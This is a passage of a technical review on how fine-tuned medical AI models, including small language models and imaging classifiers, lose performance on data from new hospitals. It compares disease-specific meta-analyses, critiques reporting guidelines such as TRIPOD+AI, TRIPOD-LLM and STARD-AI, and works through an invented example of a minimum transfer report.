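A tuned model can lose performance on new data and still do better there than it did before tuning. Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, tested this with three general models of one to two billion weights each. They used LoRA to tune the models on a mixture of Italian medical tasks, then tested them on six datasets left out of tuning. For comparison, they gave the untuned versions four examples of each task and forced their answers into the right format.

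On average, tuning raised the scores on the six unfamiliar datasets by 3.9 to 11.9 points out of 100. The average conceals a large difference between the two kinds of task, which is clear when the results for each are averaged separately:

| Model | Marking medical terms, untuned | Marking medical terms, tuned | Exam questions, untuned | Exam questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.3 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
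| Gemma-3-1B | 25.6 | 39.7 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 34.0 |

The whole gain came from marking medical terms, which is scored by strict F1. Tuning did not help with multiple-choice exam questions, and it made Qwen3-1.7B clearly worse at them. Tuning seems to have taught the models to find phrases and mark where they start and end, a skill that carries over to new notes, without adding much medical knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B may have lost some knowledge, although the experiment cannot show whether feature distortion was the reason.

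The gain in marking terms also depended on how similar the terms were to those in the tuning data. One dataset covers cognitive symptoms in psychiatric records, a category that none of the tuning data contained. All three models improved least on it, by 3 to 19 points. Another dataset covers the same clinical entities as one of the tuning datasets, but in different notes. The tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.8 on it, a fairly small loss from 59.8 on the original dataset.

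Larger general models were much better on the unfamiliar data. On the tasks used for tuning, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9, while the untuned Qwen3-32B, a model about 19 times its size, scored 54.7. On the six other datasets, the tuned model scored 39.3 and the larger model scored 61.7. A small tuned model is therefore a sensible choice for a hospital that has annotated examples of the exact task it needs, but a poor substitute for a large model on other tasks.

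### Training on rare diseases

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSIMed*, trained a much stronger general model, Qwen3.6-27B, to diagnose rare diseases from the records of the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. They combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples that end in the recorded diagnosis, with reinforcement learning, in which it answers questions and receives a reward for good answers. A frozen copy of the model wrote many of these questions from medical literature.

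They then tested the model on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 consultation, writing and research tasks written by doctors. They had not used any of these tasks in training. Another language model graded the answers against each doctor's list of criteria.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Rare diseases, Boston | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.334 | 0.291 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.421 | 0.290 |
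| Reinforcement learning only | 0.350 | 0.303 |
| Both | 0.516 | 0.280 |

The version that was best at diagnosis in Boston was the worst on the unfamiliar tasks. With both kinds of training, the model easily beat GPT-5.6, a general model with no training on the task, whose best score on the Boston cases was 0.399. But those cases came from the same hospital as the training records, and the correct answers came from that hospital's diagnosis codes, so the model may partly have learned how the hospital codes its patients.

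The gain from 0.291 to 0.303 that Dai and colleagues emphasize is weak evidence for their claim that training on diagnosis generalizes. They reported the version with reinforcement learning because it had the best HealthBench score of their training variants, so in effect they chose the model on the external data. The score also ranged from 0.289 to 0.308 depending on which model wrote the practice questions. It is safer to conclude that training on diagnosis did little harm elsewhere and possibly a little good.

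### Medically tuned and general models

On HealthBench Professional, three open medical models (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and Lingshu-32B) scored 0.145 or less, about half the score of Qwen3.6-27B without further training. The gap can't be attributed to medical tuning, because two of the three models are far smaller than Qwen3.6-27B and the Lingshu models date from 2025.

Ferrazzi and colleagues made a more even comparison in their Italian study. They gave MedGemma-27B and the general model Qwen3-32B four examples of each task in their main collection, without tuning either further. MedGemma averaged 53.8 and Qwen 54.7. MedGemma was slightly better at marking medical terms (52.4 compared with 49.7), Qwen was slightly better at analysing arguments (66.3 compared with 62.6), and they were almost equal on exam questions (83.2 and 82.8). Medical tuning gave MedGemma no overall advantage over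 a general model of similar size, but the two come from different model families, so a weaker starting point could be hiding the benefit of tuning. Comparing MedGemma with the Gemma 3 model it came from, as Sinhal and colleagues did on images of bowel tissue, would isolate the effect of medical tuning.

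## How losses differ between diseases

Reviews of a single disease collect many models for the same diagnosis or outcome, so they could help show in which diseases models lose more performance at a new hospital. They compare internal and external tests in two ways. A paired comparison measures the drop in performance by subtracting a model's external score from its internal score. An unpaired comparison does not measure a drop, because it compares the average internal score of one group of models with the average external score of another group, which may partly overlap with the first. Few of these reviews separate fine-tuned models from models trained from scratch, so they are poor evidence about fine-tuning itself.

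### Parkinson's disease

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that recognize Parkinson's disease from brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies used external data, and only ten of those reported internal and external scores that could be compared. Eight of the ten models did worse on the external data.

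| Data | Measure | Internal | External | Source of the outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% | A hospital in Jammu |
| Brain imaging | Accuracy | 96% | 67% | 40 scans from another dataset |
| EEG | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% | Iowa |
| EEG | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% | Iowa |
| EEG | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% | San Diego, New Mexico and Iowa |
| Several types combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% | Two other datasets |
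| Handwriting | Balanced accuracy | About 82% | 38% to 65% | A language left out of training |
| Voice | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 | Italian and English recordings |
| Voice | AUC | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.82 | Clinical recordings and other English speech |
| Spinal fluid | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 | University of Pennsylvania |

EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, seems to transfer well, and voice and handwriting badly, but the outside tests were not equally hard. The handwriting model was tested in a language it had not trained on, and its worst balanced accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. The EEG models were tested only at another American university. All three EEG comparisons also involved the recordings from Iowa, so they are not independent, and the public EEG datasets often have fewer than 50 participants.

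Brain imaging had both the largest gain and the largest loss. The model that fell to 67% classified 27 of 40 scans correctly, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 80%. An unlucky sample of patients therefore can't explain the fall from 96%, but an inflated internal score might. Pinto Neto and Pinho describe a study in which putting slices of the same person's brain scan in both the training and test data raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. If this model's internal test had the same flaw, most of its 29-point drop would have occurred on new patients at the original site too.

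The result for combined data may be too favourable. One of the two outside datasets was OASIS-3, which the review elsewhere describes as a group of people without Parkinson's. If that description is right, the 96.2% accuracy on OASIS-3 mostly shows that the model rarely detects Parkinson's in people who don't have it.

At least two of the ten models used pretrained networks. The model tested in Jammu combined several, and the voice model with an internal AUC of 0.89 used WavLM, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. Pinto Neto and Pinho suggest that pretrained speech features may help models generalize. The WavLM model lost less than the other voice model (0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.20), but the two had different outside tests. The spinal fluid model was a random forest trained from scratch.

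The labels are another source of uncertainty. According to the review, specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80% to 84% of the time, and general neurologists about 73%. A model that agrees with 99% of the labels is therefore probably reproducing some wrong diagnoses, and it could lose accuracy at a clinic whose doctors make different mistakes. This is hard to check because 61% of the studies did not state how doctors made the diagnosis.

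### Six diseases compared

The next table compares Parkinson's with five other conditions. The figures for lupus, an autoimmune disease, come from *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Those for kidney disease caused by diabetes come from *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), and those for ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, come from *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

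Some patients with oesophageal cancer have no living tumour left after the treatment they receive before surgery. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews models meant to identify these patients from scans. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (Mok, Cheng and Chu, 2025) reviews models that mostly predict how well patients with psychosis will cope socially and at work.

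| Disease | Comparison | Studies | Internal and external results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Paired | 10 | Eight fell and two rose; changes in accuracy from −29 to +1.8 points |
| Psychosis | Paired | 4 | All fell; the largest reported drop was from 78.9% to 59.3% in balanced accuracy |
| Lupus | Unpaired | 20 internal, 9 external | Sensitivity 0.92 and 0.90 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | Unpaired | 25 internal, 8 external | AUC 0.839 and 0.830 |
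| Oesophageal cancer | Unpaired | 27 internal, 16 external | AUC 0.86 and 0.84 |
| Ulcerative colitis | Unpaired | 5 internal, 4 external | AUC 0.83 and 0.87 |

Parkinson's and psychosis show the largest losses in this table, but they are also the only two diseases with paired comparisons. The unpaired differences range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.04. The three Parkinson's models with paired AUCs lost between 0.07 and 0.20, and the average paired loss in Rockenschaub and colleagues' review of intensive care models was 0.037. The apparent difference between diseases could therefore come largely from how the reviewers made the comparison.

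The unpaired differences are also too uncertain to rank against each other. In lupus, the 95% interval for external sensitivity is 0.77 to 0.96, which includes the internal value of 0.92. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.6 for the difference in sensitivity, although Wang and colleagues call the difference between internal and external performance significant.

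The reviewers also defined "external" differently. In diabetic kidney disease, only four of the eight external tests used an independent dataset. Three used later patients from the same source, and one used a separate part of the same large dataset.

### Why the external average can be higher

An external average can exceed the internal one even if every model loses performance. Suppose four models have internal AUCs of 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70, an average of 0.80. Their developers test only the best two on outside data, and their AUCs each fall by 0.04, to 0.86 and 0.81. The external average is then 0.835, which looks like a gain of 0.035.

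The review of diabetic kidney disease shows signs of this kind of selection. The internal tests covered 81 models from 25 studies (about three per study), while the external tests covered 13 models from eight studies (fewer than two per study). Researchers presumably tested only their more promising models externally, so the weaker models lowered the internal average but not the external one.

Bu and colleagues offer several explanations for the higher external AUC in ulcerative colitis. Some of the externally tested models predicted easier outcomes, such as whether a patient would respond to a drug in the short term. Some were neural networks, which may have performed better than simpler models. Researchers may also have left poor external results unpublished. Fourteen of the 30 studies in the review tested models externally, but the external average leaves out most of them because only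 four reported an AUC with a confidence interval.

One small study with a very high score also raised the internal average for colitis. Without it, the internal AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.78, and the apparent gain on outside data grows from 0.04 to 0.09. Removing this doubtful result makes the comparison look stranger, which is a good reason not to attribute the difference to the disease.

Reviewers can add to selection bias by taking only one result from each study. For oesophageal cancer, Li and colleagues used the model with the highest AUC from each paper. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the first eligible model in each paper. This changed the model in four of 16 internal datasets and three of ten external ones, and average performance fell only modestly. Choosing the best model within a paper probably had little effect here, but the check can't account for models that researchers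 never tested on outside data or never published.

The mix of tasks can also exaggerate the loss at new hospitals. Some of the lupus models detect the disease's effects on the brain, which seems to be harder than recognizing lupus itself (average specificity of 0.89, compared with 0.94). Three of the nine external studies tested these models, but only four of the 20 internal ones did. Some of the small external loss in lupus may therefore come from harder tasks rather than new hospitals.

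Differences in case mix can also raise or lower the external average. The Parkinson's studies mostly compared already-diagnosed patients with healthy people or other comparison groups, so even their external tests are weak evidence of how well the models would perform on patients with early or doubtful symptoms.

### What the averages hide

The external prediction interval for sensitivity in lupus runs from 0.32 to 0.99, so a model from this literature might detect anywhere from 32 to 99 of every 100 people with lupus at a new hospital. The average of 0.90 is therefore almost no help to a hospital estimating how many patients its own model would miss. The interval for specificity is also wide, from 0.53 to 0.99. Both intervals may be too wide for a single model because the review pools different models, as other reviews do.

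Wang and colleagues also report a much narrower prediction interval for sensitivity for deep learning models (0.85 to 0.97) than for traditional ones (0.44 to 0.99), and suggest that deep learning performs more consistently. But only two of the ten deep learning studies had an external test, compared with seven of the 19 others. The deep learning models may look more consistent mainly because a smaller share of them were tested on outside data.

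The review of diabetic kidney disease has a similar problem. Its prediction interval was narrower for external AUCs (0.64 to 0.97) than for internal ones (0.56 to 1.00), which Li and colleagues take as a sign of stable performance and better generalizability. Selection could equally explain the difference, since the external group contained fewer and probably better models.

Averages can also conceal large changes in individual models. In the oesophageal cancer review, four types of algorithm appear in exactly one internal and one external test. The patient numbers match a single study in each case, so these are almost certainly paired results:

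| Algorithm | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraTrees (many decision trees) | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Fully convolutional network | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 3D convolutional network | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Vision-Mamba (a neural network) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The ExtraTrees model found only two of the 19 patients whose tumours had disappeared. Its specificity rose, so its scores may have shifted downwards while its threshold stayed the same. The two convolutional networks changed in the opposite direction. These changes partly cancel out in an average, but they could be serious for patients. A doctor using the fully convolutional network to decide who could avoid surgery would have wrongly cleared 8% of patients with remaining cancer in the internal test and 25% in the external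 one.

These estimates are rough because the 16 external tests included an average of about 15 patients with no remaining tumour, and one included only four. All but one of the 33 studies came from China, so the review provides little evidence about transfer between countries.

### Using a model on a different disease

Researchers have rarely taken a model tuned on one disease and tested it on patients with another. A diagnostic classifier can't identify a disease it wasn't trained on, so such a test makes sense only if both groups share an outcome or a task. The readmission model that did much worse on heart failure patients than on general patients is one example, although its developers trained it from scratch. MedSAM, tuned on skin lesions and tested on breast images, is another, but that test changed the type of image as well as the disease.

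One study in the Parkinson's review transferred a model between diseases. Its researchers pretrained a brain-imaging model on datasets for autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, along with OASIS-3, and evaluated it on the main public Parkinson's dataset. Its accuracy was 81.8%, well below the review's median of 97.1% for brain imaging. The researchers presumably trained it further on Parkinson's scans, since it could not otherwise have learned to identify the disease. The result therefore concerns the value of pretraining on other diseases, and there is no separate internal score for calculating a loss. A fairer test would compare the same network with and without that pretraining.

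### Can diseases be ranked?

The evidence does not support ranking diseases by how much performance models lose. For Parkinson's, the changes in accuracy of two brain-imaging models differed by about 31 points, far more than the average changes for any two diseases differed. A fair ranking would need paired results for several diseases, with the same kind of model, the same hospitals and the same metric.

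Chest X-rays come closest to allowing a fair comparison of losses between diseases, because one network can look for several findings in the same images. But in Cohen and colleagues' X-ray tests, the differences in loss between findings probably depended as much on labelling as on the diseases.

There is better evidence that losses depend on how researchers define and record the outcome. In one of the psychosis studies, regression models predicted several outcomes in people with a first episode. Predictions of who would return to work remained strong on outside data, while predictions of quality of life were weaker. A plausible reason is that hospitals can record employment more consistently than satisfaction with life. Predictions of length of stay may have transferred badly from Boston to Dresden for a similar reason.

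Comparing the size of drops still requires care when outcomes differ. Mok and colleagues describe a psychosis model that lost only 2.3% in accuracy, which they consider satisfactory, but its accuracy was only 62% to 68%. The model that fell from 78.9% to 59.3% started from a higher accuracy, so it could fall further. Its developers trained it on 70 patients and tested it on 54 in a treatment trial, so the small samples and the treatment may both have contributed to the drop.

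The evidence for a pattern by data type is weaker. Models trained on voice or handwriting could lose more performance because both vary with language and recording equipment, but the Parkinson's studies do not separate the effect of data type from the difficulty of the outside test. Researchers could separate them by recording the voice, handwriting and EEG of the same patients at two hospitals, training a model on each type of data at the first, and testing all three models at the second.

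## What a paper must report for its transfer claim to be comparable

Diseases are hard to rank by performance loss, mainly because few papers report both an internal and an external score for the same model on the same metric. Surveys of published papers have found that other essential details are often missing too.

### What papers leave out

Readers can't always tell which data a score comes from, because papers use "validation" in different senses. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning models that diagnose disease from medical images. "Validation" meant tuning the model in 118 of them, testing it in 74, and both in nine. About 59% of the papers in medical journals used the word for tuning alone, as did 58% of those elsewhere, so readers can't infer the meaning from the type of journal. A "validation AUC"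 of 0.90 may therefore come from cases the developers used to choose their settings. In 68 of the papers, the researchers did not test the model on held-out data.

Of the 30 ulcerative colitis studies that Bu and colleagues reviewed, only six included both internal and external validation, and only two gave both AUCs with confidence intervals.

Most papers don't report calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, and found an explicit calibration analysis in only nine. Calibration curves appeared in 12 of the 30 colitis studies. In 15 of the 45 surgical studies, researchers tested the main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators.

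*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) covered far more papers. It identified a calibration assessment in 36% of 1,063 neurosurgery studies, and 58% had only internal validation or none. The average AUC was 0.86 both across all studies that reported one and across those with external or later test data. The comparison is unpaired, so the equal averages do not show that the models lost no performance on new data. Very few studies reported an AUC below 0.70, so researchers may also have left poor results unpublished. Only eight of the studies used foundation models, so the review is poor evidence of how well authors describe fine-tuning.

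Even the results of external validation studies can be impossible to combine. Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, found 239 papers that developed models to detect lung cancer on microscope slides, and only about 10% described an external validation. The 22 external validation studies differed too much in task, metric and unit of analysis for a meta-analysis. Some researchers scored whole slides and others scored small patches. Seventeen studies reported AUC, but only four reported sensitivity or specificity, and three did not make clear how many samples they tested.

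The most common task was to tell types of lung cancer apart. Of the 16 studies of this task, four gave a 95% confidence interval, four gave only an ambiguous ± figure, and eight gave no measure of variability.

### What the current checklists cover

A reporting guideline is a checklist of facts that a paper should include. Many journals now require one, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). The table compares three guidelines on the details that matter most for a transfer claim.

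| | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | STARD-AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Prediction models | Language models in healthcare | Accuracy of AI diagnostic tests |
| Differences between training and test data | Yes | Some studies, if data are available | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results by hospital | If examined | No | If analysed |
| Source of the threshold | Development papers only | Classification and forecasting | Yes |
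| Base model's name and version | No specific item | Yes | No specific item |
| Fine-tuning procedure | General item on model building | Some studies | General item on development |
| Untuned and local baselines | No | No | No |

Collins and colleagues wrote TRIPOD+AI for models that use either regression or machine learning. It has 27 main items, or 52 with their subdivisions. Authors have to give the number and location of the centres, compare the distribution of important variables in the development and test data, and report any recalibration and the performance after it. Kim and colleagues had hoped that the guideline would deal with the word "validation". It uses "evaluation" instead, although one item still refers to "the development or validation of a prediction model".

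The guideline still has two gaps, even for ordinary models. It requires a team to report differences in performance between hospitals only if the team examined them, so a paper could follow the guideline and report only a single pooled AUC for seven hospitals. The item on thresholds applies only to papers that develop a model, so a second team that tests the model elsewhere doesn't have to explain where its threshold came from.

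Collins and colleagues did not consider foundation models when they developed TRIPOD+AI. Authors must describe "all model building steps", but they could reasonably believe that a sentence such as "we fine-tuned a pretrained network" is enough. They must also describe the development data, but the guideline does not specify whether this includes the pretraining data. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital whose data were used for pretraining counts as external.

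*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) filled some of these gaps. It requires all authors to give the model's name, version and last training date, and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data. These dates can help rule out leakage, since a model can't have trained on notes written after its last training date. For older notes, the dates don't show whether a particular hospital supplied text for pretraining.

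The item on fine-tuning procedures applies to papers that develop a model or a method, but not to those that only evaluate an existing one. Evaluators should cite the original developers' information or state that it is unavailable. Gallifant and colleagues also warn against "single-point estimates that proclaim universal validation", yet their checklist has no item on confidence intervals or results by hospital. They wrote the checklist for text-only models and planned for a panel to review it every three months, so the items may have changed since January 2025.

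STARD-AI, by Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), covers studies of how accurately an AI test identifies a condition. It adds or modifies 18 items compared with the 2015 STARD guideline. The wording is in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy that one research team filled in. Several items are directly relevant to external testing. Authors must report how the external data differ from the training, validation and test sets, how severe the disease was, and whether the proportion of ill patients matches what doctors would see in practice. They must also separate thresholds chosen in advance from exploratory ones, and describe the test in enough detail for others to replicate it. That description should include the base model and the weights that changed, but no item mentions either.

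CLAIM is a checklist for medical imaging studies that use AI. It has items on external testing and on how developers set the model's starting weights, so a study that starts from a pretrained network should name it. A paper can satisfy both items without reporting whether fine-tuning helped or harmed the model at a new hospital.

Reviewers use a different kind of tool to judge whether a study's results can be trusted. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates one from 2019. It assesses model development and model evaluation separately, each in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Alghoul and colleagues used it to check, among other things, whether the same patients appeared in the development and test data and whether developers kept tuning separate from testing. Their list of checks does not include pretraining data, although a reviewer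 could count it as overlap if that data included the test hospital's.

An appraisal tool also depends on what authors report. Ghimire and colleagues often could not judge the risk of bias from a study's predictors or outcome because the paper lacked the necessary details.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

Some evidence suggests that reporting guidelines make papers more complete, especially when authors know them well (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022, *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*). For the newer guidelines, most of the evidence is about how well papers follow them, and compliance is poor. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that information about the data was often incomplete. Of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large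 Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one cited a guideline for language models, and none published its prompts in full.

These results do not show that the guidelines failed, because authors could not have followed a checklist that did not exist when they wrote. Comparing papers assessed with different checklists can also mislead. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* assessed machine-learning papers with TRIPOD+AI and conventional ones with the older TRIPOD, and cautions that the extra items in TRIPOD+AI may have affected the comparison between the two groups. None of these studies tested whether a checklist makes two papers' performance drops easier to compare.

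Reporting is incomplete partly because authors do not use existing guidelines. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* notes that two checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, already cover almost everything it found missing from trial reports. Following existing guidelines would only partly fix the reporting of transfer claims, because the three in the table do not require an untuned or a local baseline.

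### A minimum report

The list below is a synthesis of these gaps and of the problems that make performance drops hard to compare. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether it works. A paper that claims a fine-tuned model transfers well should give:

1. The base model's name and version, and whether any test hospital supplied pretraining data. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.
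2. The fine-tuning data, the weights that changed, the learning rate, and the rule for stopping and for choosing the final version.
3. Internal and external scores for the same final weights on the same metric, with confidence intervals for both scores and for the drop.
4. Separate results for each hospital, with the number of patients who did and did not have the condition.
5. The calibration intercept and slope at each hospital.
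6. The data used to choose the threshold, and the sensitivity and specificity at each hospital with that threshold unchanged.
7. A comparison of the patients, equipment and labelling at each hospital.
8. The score of the same base model without fine-tuning, on the same patients.
9. The score of a local model at each external hospital, or the reason there isn't one.

For an encoder, the baseline without fine-tuning is a linear probe on the frozen features. For a language model, it can be the original model with a prompt and a few examples, as in Ferrazzi and colleagues' Italian study. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether performance drops because the new hospital's data are harder or because of the fine-tuning.

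*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) measured how much a missing baseline can inflate a model's apparent gain. It audited 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory results. In 78 studies with a separate model for every kind of data, the combined model's AUC was on average 0.046 higher than the best single-source model's. If that best single-source model had been left out, the average gain would have appeared to be 0.108. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with a weak alternative could exaggerate its benefit in the same way.

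### The report filled in for one study

In an invented study, a team fine-tunes a chest X-ray encoder at hospital A to detect pneumonia and tests it at hospitals B, C and D. The confidence intervals come from the Hanley and McNeil formula.

The encoder is version 2 of a model pretrained on X-rays from 12 hospitals. Its developers published the list, and none of the four hospitals is on it. The team trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00001 until the AUC on a separate group of A's patients stopped rising. They used the same group to choose a threshold of 0.25. None of these patients appears in the internal test.

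| | A (internal) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with and without pneumonia | 200 and 800 | 100 and 900 | 150 and 600 | 60 and 540 |
| AUC, fine-tuned model | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) |
| AUC, frozen encoder | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| AUC, local model | Same model | 0.89 | 0.88 | Too few patients to train one |
| Calibration intercept | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
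| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sensitivity at A's threshold | 82% | 80% | 78% | 63% |
| Specificity at A's threshold | 82% | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| X-rays taken at the bedside | 15% | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Source of the labels | Radiologists | Radiologists | Radiologists | Billing codes |

The average external AUC is 0.85, so the drop is 0.05, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.09. The prediction interval for a fourth hospital would be wider.

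A paper that reported only the average would leave out most of what a hospital needs to know. B and C would gain only 0.01 to 0.02 in AUC from a local model, so they could sensibly install this one. D should not install it as it is, because the old threshold misses more than a third of the cases there. D's calibration intercept of 0.6 means that the actual odds of pneumonia are about 1.8 times the predicted odds, which helps to explain the missed cases. The report can't show why D is different, because its patients, equipment and labels all differ from A's, but the team could start investigating by having radiologists relabel some of D's X-rays.

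The frozen encoder and the fine-tuned model both have an average external AUC of 0.85, so fine-tuning added 0.03 at A and nothing on average elsewhere. The fine-tuned model has the larger drop mainly because its internal score was higher.

### Two papers with a "5% drop"

In the abstract, the first team writes that performance fell by 5%, meaning the 0.05 drop in AUC. A second team fine-tunes a similar model at hospital E, tests it at hospital F and also reports a 5% drop. The abstracts make the two models look equally robust, but the full reports do not:

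| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Score that fell by "5%" | AUC, from 0.90 to 0.85 | Accuracy, from 92% to 87% |
| Drop in AUC | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) |
| External hospitals | 3 | 1 |
| External patients with pneumonia | 310 | 40 |
| Internal sensitivity | 82% | 80% |
| External sensitivity, same threshold | 63% to 80% | 50% |
| External AUC, fine-tuned model | 0.85 | 0.83 |
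| External AUC, frozen encoder | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gap to a local model | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.09 |

The second model's accuracy fell from 92% at hospital E to 87% at hospital F, which understates how much worse it became at detecting pneumonia. At hospital E, it correctly classified 160 of the 200 test patients with pneumonia and 760 of the 800 without it. At hospital F, it correctly classified only 20 of the 40 with pneumonia and 328 of the 360 without it. Classifying every patient at hospital F as free of pneumonia would have been more accurate (90%).

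The lower prevalence at hospital F hid part of the loss. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 80% and 95%, accuracy would have risen to 93.5%, because the model is better at recognizing patients without pneumonia and they make up a larger share of patients there.

The baselines also lead to different decisions. In the first study, fine-tuning made no difference on average at the new hospitals. In the second, the frozen encoder did better than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged useful features, although 40 cases are too few to be sure. Hospital F would probably do best to train its own model.

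### Objections

Reporting the local baseline takes the most extra work, because each hospital needs enough labelled patients to train a model as well as to test one. Teams that can't do this should be able to leave it out and explain why. Most of the other figures need little more than the predictions and outcomes that the team already has. A linear probe takes little work to train, and Feng makes a similar point about multimodal studies, where fitting the extra comparison models adds little work once the researchers have the data. Where a journal's word limit is tight, Collins and colleagues allow authors to put details in supplementary material or refer to a public protocol.

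Editors and peer reviewers also have to check the report. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes checking papers against a guideline as time-intensive and examines whether language models could do it for clinical trials. A short table of numbers should be easier for either a person or a model to check than a 50-item checklist.

Privacy is a better reason for leaving something out. A hospital may not want the public to know that a model works badly on its patients, and a table with three or four ill patients could reveal something about one of them. Authors can usually address both concerns by calling the hospitals B, C and D, giving ranges for small counts and merging very small sites. The report contains no individual records, and a hospital can run the model itself and send back only the totals. Merging sites loses information,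 so authors should say when they have done it.

A developer that keeps its pretraining data confidential could still tell a research team whether a particular hospital is among the sources. If it refuses, the team can only report that the overlap is unknown. Readers should then treat the external test as less certain, but the paper is still more useful than one that doesn't mention the problem. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of language models on summarizing medical evidence, includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that marks the models' training data as "not reported".

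The last objection is that authors may follow a checklist only in form. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality, so a bad study can have a complete checklist. Most entries in the completed STARD-AI checklist are pointers such as "Methods; Statistical analysis; paragraph 1", which show where the authors discuss a topic but not whether they did the work well. The team left the rows on sample size and on error and fairness analysis blank.

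Authors can also do the right analysis and then overstate what it shows. Feng found that an estimated 32% of studies with a decision-curve analysis, which calculates net benefit at different thresholds, claimed that the model would improve care, compared with 6.5% of studies without one. None of the studies had evaluated its model prospectively.

Journals could reduce box-ticking by asking for numbers instead of page references. Authors could still choose a weak baseline or an easy hospital, but readers would see which ones they chose. In the second invented study, the sensitivity of 50% alone would have shown that "a 5% drop" was misleading.
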